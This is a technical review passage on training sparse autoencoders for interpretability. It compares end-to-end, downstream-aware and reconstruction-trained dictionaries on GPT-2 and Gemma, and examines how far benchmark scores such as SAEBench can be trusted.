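The behavior-trained dictionaries do about 40% as much damage as the local ones at layer 2 and about 65 to 70% as much at layer 10. The theory predicts this narrowing, since directions differ less in sensitivity near the output. But the first table shows no sign of it, and at layer 10 the local dictionary still needs more than twice as many active latents for a similar loss. One network and three layers are too few to confirm or refute the prediction.

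The smaller number of live latents is a weaker result than the smaller L0. It holds when the dictionaries have equal loss, but when they have similar L0, the end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 has more live latents than the local one (25,000 against 21,000), and only e2e+downstream has fewer (15,000). Braun and colleagues also noticed that dictionaries with larger gradients tended to end up with fewer live latents, and that raising the learning rate reduced the number for all three types with little loss of accuracy. Part of the difference in the number of live latents may therefore come from the size of the training steps.

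The researchers repeated the main comparison on TinyStories-1M, a one-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Most of those runs were local or pure end-to-end. End-to-end training again gave a better loss for the same number of active or live latents.

### What happens at later layers

The end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 matched the local one on loss, but its squared errors were much larger at every later layer. The e2e+downstream dictionary had larger errors than the local one at layer 6, where its training loss has no reconstruction term, but by the last layers their errors were almost the same. Results at layers 2 and 10 followed the same pattern.

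Braun and colleagues interpret the large errors at later layers as a sign that the network reaches the same output through a different computation, which the downstream terms were meant to prevent. But the errors could also arise if the end-to-end dictionary drops a direction that no later layer uses. That component would then be missing from the residual stream at later layers, adding to the squared error at each one, even though the network's computation would be unchanged. Squared error at later layers can't distinguish this harmless difference from a changed computation.

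Some of the difference came from the shrinkage of the reconstructions. When the researchers rescaled all activations to a standard length, the explained variance of the behavior-trained dictionaries rose substantially, but the three types kept the same order. At positions after the first token, e2e+downstream reconstructions were 0.74, 0.56 and 0.32 times the original length at layers 2, 6 and 10, so the downstream terms only partly corrected the shrinkage. Both behavior-trained types also reproduced the direction of the activation less well than local dictionaries did, but the local dictionaries had about twice as many active latents because these comparisons hold the loss equal and let L0 vary.

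At layer 6, GPT-2 gives the first token an activation with a length of around 3,000, far above that of other tokens. Local dictionaries reproduced the first token's activation length almost exactly at all three layers, while pure end-to-end dictionaries shrank it to between 0.08 and 0.16 of the original. The e2e+downstream dictionaries kept 0.99 of it at layers 6 and 10 but only 0.14 at layer 2. Perhaps the later layers rebuild most of the length when the dictionary sits that early, in which case the downstream loss terms would barely penalize the shrinkage.

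### Different features with each seed

The random seed set each dictionary's starting weights and the passages it trained on. Changing the seed barely affected the scores of any dictionary type, but it changed the features of pure end-to-end dictionaries far more than those of the other two types. Braun and colleagues measured the change in features by finding, for each latent's decoder direction, the most similar direction in a dictionary trained with a second seed. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

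Latents with poorly matched decoder directions may still represent the same thing. The decoder of an end-to-end dictionary can add any component the later layers ignore, so two latents could fire on the same tokens and still write different vectors. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on Apollo Research's Alignment Forum summary of its work, then tested it by measuring the overlap between the tokens on which pairs of latents from different seeds fired. After excluding latents that fired fewer than ten times, this overlap was also much lower for end-to-end dictionaries, so the latents differ in what they respond to as well.

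Local dictionaries are not always stable either. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK reconstruction dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents matched across two seeds. ReLU dictionaries with the $\|z\|_1$ penalty, the kind in the GPT-2 comparison, were more stable in their tests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of other training runs. At layer 7 of GPT-2, they found that under 1% of latents were unstable with the ReLU encoder, compared with 5 to 12% with TopK.

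Since the ReLU encoder is about as stable as these dictionaries get, the instability of the end-to-end runs comes from the loss. But the stability of e2e+downstream dictionaries is known only for that encoder, and a TopK version might be less stable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the latents that changed with the seed mattered little to the output in their reconstruction-trained dictionaries. Masking these unstable latents raised the network's loss much less than masking stable ones, even though the researchers masked four times as many to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. This is reassuring for reconstruction training, but the result is hard to extend to end-to-end dictionaries, where a latent survives the sparsity penalty only by helping to preserve the output. Two end-to-end dictionaries can therefore differ in latents that matter to the output.

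### What the latents represent

Having fewer active latents would be of little use if nobody could interpret them. To compare interpretability, Braun and colleagues sampled about 200 latents from each local and e2e+downstream dictionary. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each latent from five texts that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on twenty other texts that also activated it strongly. The latent's score was the accuracy of these predictions.

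Between dictionaries with similar L0, the average scores differed by at most 0.03 at any layer, well within the margin of error. Between dictionaries with similar loss, the e2e+downstream latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. In the second comparison, the local dictionary had about twice as many active latents as the e2e+downstream one, so the gain may come from sparsity instead of the features themselves. The results therefore suggest only that training on behavior did not make latents harder to interpret. The test used only strongly activating texts, so it did not measure how well the explanations fit weak activations.

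Many e2e+downstream latents at layer 6 had a close counterpart in the local dictionary, while a second group pointed in quite different directions. Because of the close counterparts, the researchers suggested starting behavior-aware training from a finished local dictionary, which later work on short fine-tuning took up. Latents in the local dictionary were also more crowded. Their average cosine similarity to their nearest neighbor within the dictionary was 0.04 higher than for e2e+downstream and 0.166 higher than for pure end-to-end. Such crowding often indicates *feature splitting*, where several latents divide one feature into narrower cases.

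To see which features differed, the researchers mapped the local and e2e+downstream directions with UMAP, which tries to place similar directions close together in two dimensions. They picked out seven regions at layer 6 and read through the latents in each. The local dictionary has about 26,000 live latents and the e2e+downstream dictionary has about 15,000, so if both types were spread evenly, the baseline in each region would be about 1.7 local latents for every e2e+downstream one.

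| What the latents in the region respond to | Local | E2e+downstream | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions late in the passage | 91 | 18 | 5.1 |
| End-of-text tokens and some line breaks | 2 | 48 | 0.04 |
| "By" and "from" | 31 | 20 | 1.6 |
| "At" | 19 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Places where a new sentence or idea begins (two regions) | 75 | 22 | 3.4 |
| Particular words and phrases | 71 | 41 | 1.7 |

The late-position latents, which fire only far into a passage, are the clearest example of something local training keeps and e2e+downstream training mostly drops. GPT-2 has to track position, but knowing that a token is exactly the 900th probably helps little in predicting the next word. The researchers could not rule out that the e2e+downstream dictionary has position latents elsewhere on the map.

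The latent counts for "by" are no higher than the dictionary sizes would predict, so the evidence for splitting comes from what individual latents respond to. The local dictionary has separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by", "Posted by" and "step-by-step", while the e2e+downstream latents in the same region each respond to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Similarly, the local dictionary has a latent for "announced at" or "presented at" that has no counterpart in the e2e+downstream dictionary. In the last region in the table, however, the e2e+downstream latents may be the more specific ones.

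The latents for new sentences are harder to dismiss as detail that the network doesn't use. One local latent fires at full stops and line breaks in technical text, where "Additionally" or "Specifically" might follow. Another fires at full stops in baking recipes and raises the probability of "Then" or "Afterwards". Whether a text is a recipe clearly affects which word is likely to come next. An e2e+downstream dictionary might keep this information by using one latent for "recipe" and another for "end of sentence", rather than a single latent for the combination. Braun and colleagues did not test this, and counting latents can't show whether it happens.

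End-of-text tokens show the opposite pattern, with 48 latents in the e2e+downstream dictionary and only two in the local one. These tokens separate documents, so an error there could affect many later predictions through attention. That would explain why training to preserve behavior produces more latents for them, but this is a guess.

### A direction dropped at layer 10

The map for layer 10 has a region with 593 local latents and only two e2e+downstream ones. Some of the local latents are interpretable individually. They have no common subject, but they all point partly away from the first principal direction, along which the activations vary most.

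The first token of each passage has its enormous activation almost exactly along that direction. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, which named these values, finds that they work like fixed biases in the attention computation. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces them in this network to the encoding of the first position, which the first layer's MLP transforms. Activations measured along the direction fall into three groups: very large values at the first token, smaller outliers at end-of-text tokens, and everything else.

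Braun and colleagues then checked how well each dictionary reproduces the direction by correlating the original activation's component along it with the reconstruction's. For the e2e+downstream dictionary, the correlation was 0.996 at the first token and 0.262 at all later ones. The local dictionary reproduced the direction faithfully, and the e2e+downstream dictionary did much better on other principal directions than on this one.

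Finally, the researchers tested whether the network uses what the e2e+downstream dictionary had dropped. At every token after the first, they replaced the component along the first principal direction with its value at some later token of a different passage, and left the rest of the activation alone. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01 nats, and the same replacement along any of the other first 30 principal directions had a larger effect. The first principal direction resembles the theory's feature A because it accounts for the most variance even though its exact value past the first token affects the output least of the 30.

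The test swapped one typical value for another, so it shows only that differences between ordinary tokens along this direction hardly matter. It does not show that the network could do without the direction, and it probably could not at the first token, where the e2e+downstream dictionary kept the direction. The 0.01 nats figure is also an average, so a large effect on a few tokens would barely change it.

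The e2e+downstream dictionary did not lose 593 features either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle of GPT-2 this kind of direction carries 97% of the variance, and that reconstruction-trained dictionaries tend to represent it with many latents that each point partly along it. When they added a $\|z\|_1$ penalty to TopK dictionaries of 3,072 latents, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307. A local dictionary with the same penalty could well tilt hundreds of otherwise unrelated latents to reproduce one direction. Latents with the same meaning but without the tilt would lie elsewhere on the map, and nobody has looked for them there. On this reading, the e2e+downstream dictionary lost one direction and gained a tidier set of latents, which is also how Braun and colleagues describe it.

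It is less clear why the downstream term did not preserve the direction. The residual stream carries a component forward unless a later layer cancels it, so dropping the component at layer 10 should cause an error at layer 11, which the loss penalizes. The researchers do not explain this, and the explanation below is an inference from their settings.

The training configurations that nixgd released with the dictionaries in *Upload SAEs* show that the layer-10 e2e+downstream dictionary had only one later layer to match. Its downstream weight was much smaller than at layer 6 (0.05 compared with 2.5), but so was its sparsity coefficient (1.75 compared with 50). The ratio of the two matters because a latent with no effect on the output survives only if it reduces later error by more than it adds to the sparsity penalty. That ratio was about 0.03 at layer 10 and 0.05 at layer 6, so the downstream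 term was only modestly weaker relative to sparsity at layer 10. For the local dictionary at layer 10, the ratio of reconstruction weight to sparsity coefficient was about 0.17, roughly six times as high as for e2e+downstream.

The size of the component probably matters too. Squared error grows with the square of the component, so even a weak penalty is enough to preserve the huge values at the first token. The values at later tokens are much smaller and may not have justified a latent. This would fit the correlations of 0.996 and 0.262. The comparison of ratios is rough because activations differ in scale from layer to layer. Retraining the layer-10 dictionary with a larger downstream weight would be a direct test, but Braun and colleagues report no such run.

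### The Goodhart objection

The pure end-to-end runs are a hard case for Braun and colleagues' reply to Goodhart's law, the worry that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. At layer 6, the end-to-end dictionary explains performance much more efficiently than the local one, reaching the same loss with 40% as many active latents. However, a second seed produces a different set of features with an equally good score. Both sets could be usable descriptions of the network's activations, but researchers can't use the score to determine which features the network uses.

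The downstream terms add a second target because the first was not enough, which supports part of the objection. With these terms, the later activations match and the features become stable across seeds. But the loss rewards the match at later layers, so that match is no more independent as evidence than a low KL divergence is for an end-to-end dictionary. Stability across seeds is better evidence because no term in the loss rewards it.

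The published version of the paper adds a test on subject-verb agreement, a task that none of the losses targeted directly. The researchers gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The secretary near the cars has", with 1,000 examples of each of four sentence patterns. For each pattern, they measured how strongly the network preferred the correct verb form to the incorrect one, with and without a dictionary in place. A score of 100% means that the dictionary leaves this preference unchanged on average, and 0% means that the preference is no stronger than after ablating the whole residual stream.

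Braun and colleagues call the results inconclusive because they varied so much by layer and sentence pattern. At layer 10, where the dictionaries had similar L0, the local dictionary scored 68.6% on sentences like "The athletes that the managers like do", compared with 89.1% for the end-to-end dictionary and 84.2% for the e2e+downstream one. At layer 6, the e2e+downstream dictionary scored lowest on sentences like the one about the secretary, at 79.2% compared with 93.2% for the local dictionary.

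Scores above 100% also depart from the original network, so distance from 100% is a fair summary. At similar L0, the average distance across the three layers and four patterns is 8.5 percentage points for local dictionaries, 7.0 for e2e+downstream and 3.6 for end-to-end. The order is the same at similar loss, with smaller gaps. The researchers also tested how many latents the layer 6 dictionaries needed to reach a high score with all other latents fixed at their average values. The end-to-end dictionary needed comparatively few, while the local and e2e+downstream dictionaries needed similar numbers to each other. Four closely related patterns are too few to rank the methods, but the end-to-end dictionaries did best on them despite having the least stable features. Adding the downstream terms made the features stable but seems to have removed most of the improvement over local dictionaries.

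## Cheaper behavior-aware training and its benchmark scores

Lowering the reconstruction error often brings the network's predictions closer to the original ones. If it always did, training on behavior would be unnecessary. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes at the same L0 and found a clean power law between squared error and KL divergence, so whenever the squared error fell by a given factor, the KL divergence fell by a fixed factor too. The increase in cross-entropy loss also followed a power law. Researchers who only make their dictionaries larger can therefore expect behavior to improve as the squared error falls.

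The relationship between squared error and the network's loss changes when something other than dictionary size varies. At an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, TopK dictionaries raised the network's loss less than other designs with the same squared error. Gao and colleagues also let trained TopK dictionaries use more latents per token than in training. The squared error became substantially worse, but the network's loss worsened less.

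The power law describes averages over many tokens and does not hold for individual errors. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to the activations of language models. A vector's length correlated only weakly with the change in the model's loss, and the effect of adding a vector could vary a thousandfold with its direction. A larger dictionary of the same type probably makes smaller errors in much the same mix of directions. Training on behavior can help further because a different objective can change that mix.

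### A short fine-tune at the end

On GPT-2 small, end-to-end training took two to three times as long as local training. Karvonen avoids most of this extra time by training on squared error as usual and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. Typical training runs use between 250 million and 5 billion tokens, so the KL phase makes up 0.5 to 10% of the tokens. Adding this phase reduced the increase in cross-entropy loss by 20 to 50% compared with reconstruction training alone.

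Changing the loss partway through a run can make the other settings unsuitable. For example, a sparsity penalty that suits a loss of about 100 is far too strong for a loss of about 1. Karvonen avoids this by resetting α, the weight on the KL divergence, so that both terms stay equal. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, α is 500 and the loss is ½(100 + 500 × 0.2) = 100, the same as the squared error alone. The sparsity coefficient should then carry over unchanged. L0 still drifted somewhat in ReLU dictionaries, so Karvonen added a controller that adjusts the penalty by 0.1% per step to hold L0 at its target.

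The main comparison used dictionaries of 65,000 latents, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active per token, on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. A second comparison used 16,000 latents, with 80 active, on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every dictionary was trained on 500 million tokens. With 40 or more active latents, the fine-tuned dictionaries matched or beat the ones trained with the KL term throughout, in about half the time. The reduction in training time could exceed 90% for larger models, or when several dictionaries share stored activations.

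With 20 active latents, fine-tuning did worse than full training and had not converged when it ended. With 160, a dictionary trained only on squared error did about as well as one trained with the KL term throughout, though fine-tuning still improved it. Karvonen suggests that the sparsest setting needs more data or a different learning rate, and that squared error is a simpler target that suffices when many latents are active. The two-feature example suggests another reason. When few latents can fire, large features and influential ones compete for them, and 25 million tokens of fine-tuning may be too few to change which features the dictionary learned to represent over the previous 475 million, whereas 160 latents more often leave room for both.

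Karvonen calls the comparison dictionaries "end-to-end", but their loss included the squared error at the dictionary's own layer throughout training. The experiment therefore tests when to add the KL term, not the effect of removing the squared error. A separate fine-tuning run did remove it. The loss on held-out text was virtually the same with and without the squared-error term, at least over this short run, but the reconstructions were significantly worse without it. Keeping the term matters for features with little effect on the output, because only the squared error trains the dictionary to preserve them.

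### Adapting the model to the dictionary

Changing the model can also reduce its mismatch with a dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) freeze a trained dictionary and train small corrections to the network around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a layer's computation $Wx$ with $Wx + ABx$. The original weights $W$ stay fixed, while $A$ and $B$ are thin trainable matrices whose shared dimension, the rank, limits how many directions the correction can affect. The only training loss is the KL divergence between the output distributions of the original model and the adapted model with the dictionary in place.

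Chen and colleagues tested this on Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. After 15 million tokens, the adapters closed 30 to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy loss on average, leaving increases of 0.01 to 0.17 nats, but the loss got worse on 37% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also compared the method with end-to-end training on KL divergence alone, using TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents. With a dictionary inserted in Gemma-2-2B, end-to-end training took 243 hours to reach a loss of 2.57, while ordinary training followed by adaptation took 12. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training reached 2.67, lower than the adapted model's best of 2.70, but took 213 hours. The end-to-end runs may not have converged, and they did not tune the learning rate for those runs, so the speed advantage could be smaller against better-tuned end-to-end training.

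Braun and colleagues had worried that training on output would make the network compute its output in an unusual way. The adapted models showed no sign of this. Their activations after the dictionary were slightly closer to the original network's than before adaptation, although the loss did not measure this similarity.

Adaptation changes the network, as codebook models did, so the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the original. If a dictionary doesn't fix the number of active latents, adapters placed before it could reduce the loss simply by making more latents fire, so Chen and colleagues placed them only after such dictionaries. In Karvonen's tests on Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning the dictionary did slightly better than adapters throughout the model and much better than adapters placed only after the dictionary. Fine-tuning also leaves the model unchanged, so it is the better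 choice for most purposes.

### An error that is easy to correct

Karvonen found that fine-tuning the dictionary and adapting the model together helped barely more than doing either alone, which suggests that they solve largely the same problem. Karvonen also tested small adapters placed directly after the dictionary, which change its reconstruction before it enters the rest of the network. One kind was linear, $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, with thin matrices $U$ and $V$, and the other was a small two-layer network. Used alone, each achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding one after fine-tuning brought almost no further improvement.

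Karvonen concludes that reconstruction-trained dictionaries have a common source of error that several methods can correct. The linear adapter's gains do not add to those from fine-tuning, but this is weak evidence for a common source. The adapter multiplies the reconstruction by a matrix, and multiplying the decoder by that matrix has exactly the same effect, so fully fine-tuning the decoder can already make any correction the adapter can.

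The better evidence is that limited adjustments recover most of the gain. Rank-2 LoRA on the dictionary's own weights captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues adapted only the model layer just after the dictionary, they got 88% of the improvement they got by adapting every later layer. An error spread evenly over thousands of unrelated features would be hard to repair with so few adjustable directions.

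An adapter placed after the dictionary also receives only the reconstruction, so it can't restore a feature that the latents don't encode. About 60% of the gain is therefore available without the dictionary representing anything new, just by changing what the existing latents write into the residual stream. One explanation the theory suggests is that the model's output is far more sensitive to changes along a few directions than along the rest. Small systematic errors along those directions would add little to squared error but a lot to KL divergence, and a low-rank correction could remove them. Nobody has yet identified the directions involved.

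Karvonen also measured how much fine-tuning changed the weights, using cosine similarity to compare each latent's encoder and decoder vectors with their versions before fine-tuning. In TopK dictionaries of both sizes, and in the ReLU dictionary with 65,000 latents, the decoder changed more than the encoder. This is consistent with latents that respond to much the same inputs as before but add slightly different vectors to the reconstruction. In the ReLU dictionary with 16,000 latents, the encoder changed more. A smaller dictionary may have to reassign its latents to preserve behavior, but a single case is weak evidence for this.

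### Choosing latents by gradient

Olmo and colleagues bring the output into training without putting it in the loss. Their gradient SAEs still minimize squared error, but they choose the active latents partly by their influence. An ordinary TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values $z_i$. A gradient SAE keeps the $k$ with the largest scores

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\big|w_i^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\big|\right)$$

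where $w_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient of the network's cross-entropy loss with respect to the activation. The expression between the vertical bars is the slope of the loss along that direction. Multiplied by $z_i$, it estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were switched off.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, but the slopes they measured averaged two or three hundred-thousandths, so β times the average slope is only about 2 or 3. Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a slope of zero, and another has a value of 1 and a slope of 0.00005. Their scores are 3 and 1 × (1 + 5) = 6, so the smaller but more influential latent is chosen over the larger one. The larger latent can still fire when fewer other latents outscore it, and squared error still rewards the dictionary for reconstructing it.

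In the theory of small errors, the sensitivity along a direction $v$ is $v^\top G v$. This equals the expected squared slope along $v$ when the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. A gradient SAE uses only the token that actually comes next, so its estimate of this sensitivity is noisy and based on a single sample.

On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs had about the same squared error as TopK dictionaries and raised the network's loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the gradient SAEs' latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end training.

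The effect on steering was much larger. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the output tokens that its decoder direction points toward most, added that direction to the activations, and measured how much more probable those tokens became. The average increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK, with less effect on other tokens. Most of the difference came from gradient SAEs having fewer latents with no effect, since the strongest latents of the two types were about equally strong. Three human raters found the latents of gradient SAEs and TopK dictionaries about equally interpretable, and those of end-to-end dictionaries slightly less so. The steering test suits gradient SAEs well because it counts only tokens that a latent promotes directly, and selection by gradient favors latents with an immediate effect on the output.

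Using the true next token to choose latents also makes loss scores harder to interpret, because the loss measures how well the network predicts that same token. The problem is more visible in a later method, *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar gradient to choose which layer's activation to reconstruct for each token. With 64 active latents, its reconstructions lowered the loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 0.20 nats below that of the unmodified model, while an ordinary TopK dictionary raised it by 0.10 nats. Zeng, Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the dictionary removing components that are irrelevant to the prediction. But the choice of layer depends on the true next token, so some of the improvement may come from information that the unmodified model did not have. The 0.20-nat drop also means that the reconstructions changed the model's behavior.

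### What the benchmark tests measure

Lower loss is useful only if researchers can still use the latents. *SAEBench* includes eight tests of dictionaries. One measures the loss recovered, and the other seven measure whether the latents correspond to recognizable concepts and whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others.

| Test | Procedure | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
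| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent from example texts, then uses the description to predict which new texts activate it | Accurate predictions |
| Sparse probing | Researchers fit a classifier for a labeled concept, such as sentiment, to a handful of latents or just one | One or a few latents that track the concept |
| Absorption | The test looks for words that the main latent for a first letter misses and other latents cover | Few such gaps, once the scale is reversed |
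| RAVEL | Researchers copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and let the model continue the text | Paris moves to Japan, but its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Researchers train a classifier that mixes up profession and gender, then zero the latents for gender | A classifier that now judges profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Researchers zero the latents for one class and recheck the classifiers for every class | Damage to that class's classifier only |
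| Unlearning | Researchers force biology latents to negative values whenever they fire | Worse answers on hazardous biology, with other knowledge intact |

RAVEL and unlearning scores depend on the model's output after an intervention. Sparse probing, SCR and TPP need only the dictionary and stored activations, so a latent can score well on them even if the model never uses the information the latent encodes.

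Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, who built the suite, found that a better trade-off between sparsity and loss did not reliably improve the other scores. Their clearest example is the Matryoshka dictionary, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. On Gemma-2-2B it recovered less of the loss than TopK at the same L0, yet it did best on five of the eight tests at the usual sparsity levels.

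### Scores after behavior-aware training

Karvonen fine-tuned dictionaries from this suite for 15 million tokens and reran the tests. ReLU dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but did worse on SCR and TPP. The changes in TopK dictionaries were smaller and less consistent, with scores rising on SCR and TPP and falling on RAVEL and unlearning.

Karvonen argues that ReLU dictionaries change more because they start with worse reconstructions and suffer from shrinkage, which fine-tuning can undo. But shrinkage can also be repaired without using the network's output. When Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and adjusted only their strengths to reduce squared error, ReLU dictionaries improved on both squared error and the network's loss. Some of the apparent benefit of training on behavior may therefore come from repairing shrinkage, a side effect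 of the $\|z\|_1$ penalty.

Dictionaries trained with the KL term from the beginning had similar loss to the fine-tuned ones but scored notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR.

Chen and colleagues found that adapting the model while keeping the same TopK dictionary gave small gains on three benchmarks. The score for sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, average SCR from 0.289 to 0.314, and average TPP from 0.111 to 0.145. Automated interpretability and absorption scores hardly changed.

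### How far to trust the scores

Whether such differences mean anything depends on how much the scores vary by chance. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed of the test. The spread gives the smallest difference between two single scores that is unlikely to be noise:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
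|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The dictionary was for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer Chen and colleagues used. By these thresholds, their gains of 0.028 on sparse probing, 0.025 on SCR and 0.034 on TPP could all be noise, although they averaged SCR and TPP over several settings, which should make those two scores somewhat steadier.

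SCR and TPP have more fundamental problems, and Chanin recommends using neither. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, the scores of the four dictionaries Chanin tracked fell during training, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on artificial data with known features. A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35. TPP scores at the standard setting did not correlate with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. The drop in SCR for ReLU dictionaries and the gains in SCR and TPP for TopK ones are therefore little evidence about the effect of fine-tuning.

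Sparse probing was more reliable on the artificial data. On dictionaries for real language models, a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable test, and RAVEL's disentanglement score also varied little between seeds. Even these tests are poor at separating similar dictionaries. When Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants beyond chance, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with partly random, frozen weights score nearly as well as fully trained ones on both loss and sparse probing.

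Karvonen's remaining results are that fine-tuned ReLU dictionaries score higher on RAVEL and sparse probing, and that dictionaries trained with the KL term throughout score lower on RAVEL and absorption. Chanin did not audit absorption.

Karvonen suspects that the low scores come from unshuffled data, which fills each batch with related activations. In one test, raising the fine-tuning batch size from 2 passages to 32 made no significant difference to the scores, but that fine-tune was short, and the full runs used batches of a single passage for 500 million tokens. A stronger objection is that the reconstruction-trained dictionaries in the comparison were trained on the same passages in the same order, and their scores were not similarly low. Related activations within a batch could explain the gap only if they harm training with a KL term more than training without one.

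Karvonen also raises the possibility that the tests favor cleanly separated concepts, while the network's own features may be more entangled. A dictionary that described the network more faithfully could then score lower. This is plausible for absorption, which is based on the assumption that each first letter should have its own latent. It is less convincing for RAVEL, where the score depends on changing what the model writes. Latents that capture what the network uses should be effective for making such changes even if they are entangled, although RAVEL also penalizes changes to other facts.

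The KL term may lead a dictionary to different features when it is present from the start. That would fit the results on GPT-2 small, where end-to-end dictionaries trained with the same loss learned different features from seed to seed. However, Karvonen's dictionaries were also trained with a squared-error term, which should have reduced any such variation.

### Similar scores, different features

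Dictionaries trained with the same objective can score equally and still learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained reconstruction dictionaries on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations and compared them with otherwise identical ones trained on 500 million. At 25 to 50 million tokens, several scores, including loss recovered, were already close to those of the full run. Scores for RAVEL, SCR and automated interpretability showed no steady trend, and the smaller runs sometimes did better.

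The scores look close partly because of the scale. One ReLU dictionary recovered 99.0% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.3% after 500 million, so the shorter run left about 40% more of the loss unrecovered. The other tests don't understate differences in this way, and the shorter runs often did about as well as the longer ones on those too.

The features took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one in the 500-million-token dictionary, matching the encoder and decoder directions separately. They counted a latent as reproduced if both matchings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. For a dictionary on Gemma-2-2B that used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that shares its slots across a batch, the results were:

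| Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Being paired this way does not by itself show that two latents respond to similar text. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the short run responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. ReLU dictionaries did better, with 28.4% of latents reproduced at 5 million tokens and 47.3% at 50 million. Some of the shortfall may be ordinary variation between runs, since Paulo and Belrose matched only 30% of latents between two fully trained TopK dictionaries.

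The same caution applies to the claim that a short fine-tune is as good as training with the KL term throughout. The two kinds of dictionary reach a similar loss, but their RAVEL and absorption scores differ, and most of the gain from fine-tuning seems to need only small corrections to a dictionary already trained on squared error. A fine-tuned dictionary therefore probably keeps most of its original features. This helps anyone who wants to preserve features with little influence on the output, but fine-tuning would then be a poor way to get the features that end-to-end training finds while using less compute. Matching the latents of the two kinds of dictionary, as Ghosh and colleagues did for different amounts of data, would show how much they share.

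## Tests on data whose true features are known

Matching the latents of two dictionaries shows how much they share, but it can't reveal a feature that both missed. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Researchers therefore make artificial activations from directions they choose, train dictionaries on those activations, and count how many of the directions the dictionaries recover.

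### Rare features go missing

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial activations in a space of 100 dimensions, each a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. The paper tested TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing.

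In the more realistic of two tests, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four dictionary designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. Because every feature's strength follows the same distribution, a dictionary can remove much of the squared error by recovering those features alone, which is how the explained variance can be so high. Tang and colleagues' theory predicts this bias toward common features, and training on behavior would probably produce it too.

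Rarity is only part of the explanation. When the researchers made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 and had an explained variance of about 0.67. They suggest that TopK does better because it fixes the number of active latents for each activation, which makes training less likely to settle on a different set of directions.

These recovery rates also depend on how researchers train the dictionaries. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. To make the features more realistic, they made some tend to occur together and arranged others in hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Of the five designs they trained, Matryoshka matched the true features best. *Sanity Checks* tested its own four designs on the same data, and Matryoshka came last.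 The two papers used different training settings and slightly different scores, so neither ranking should count as a fixed property of the designs.

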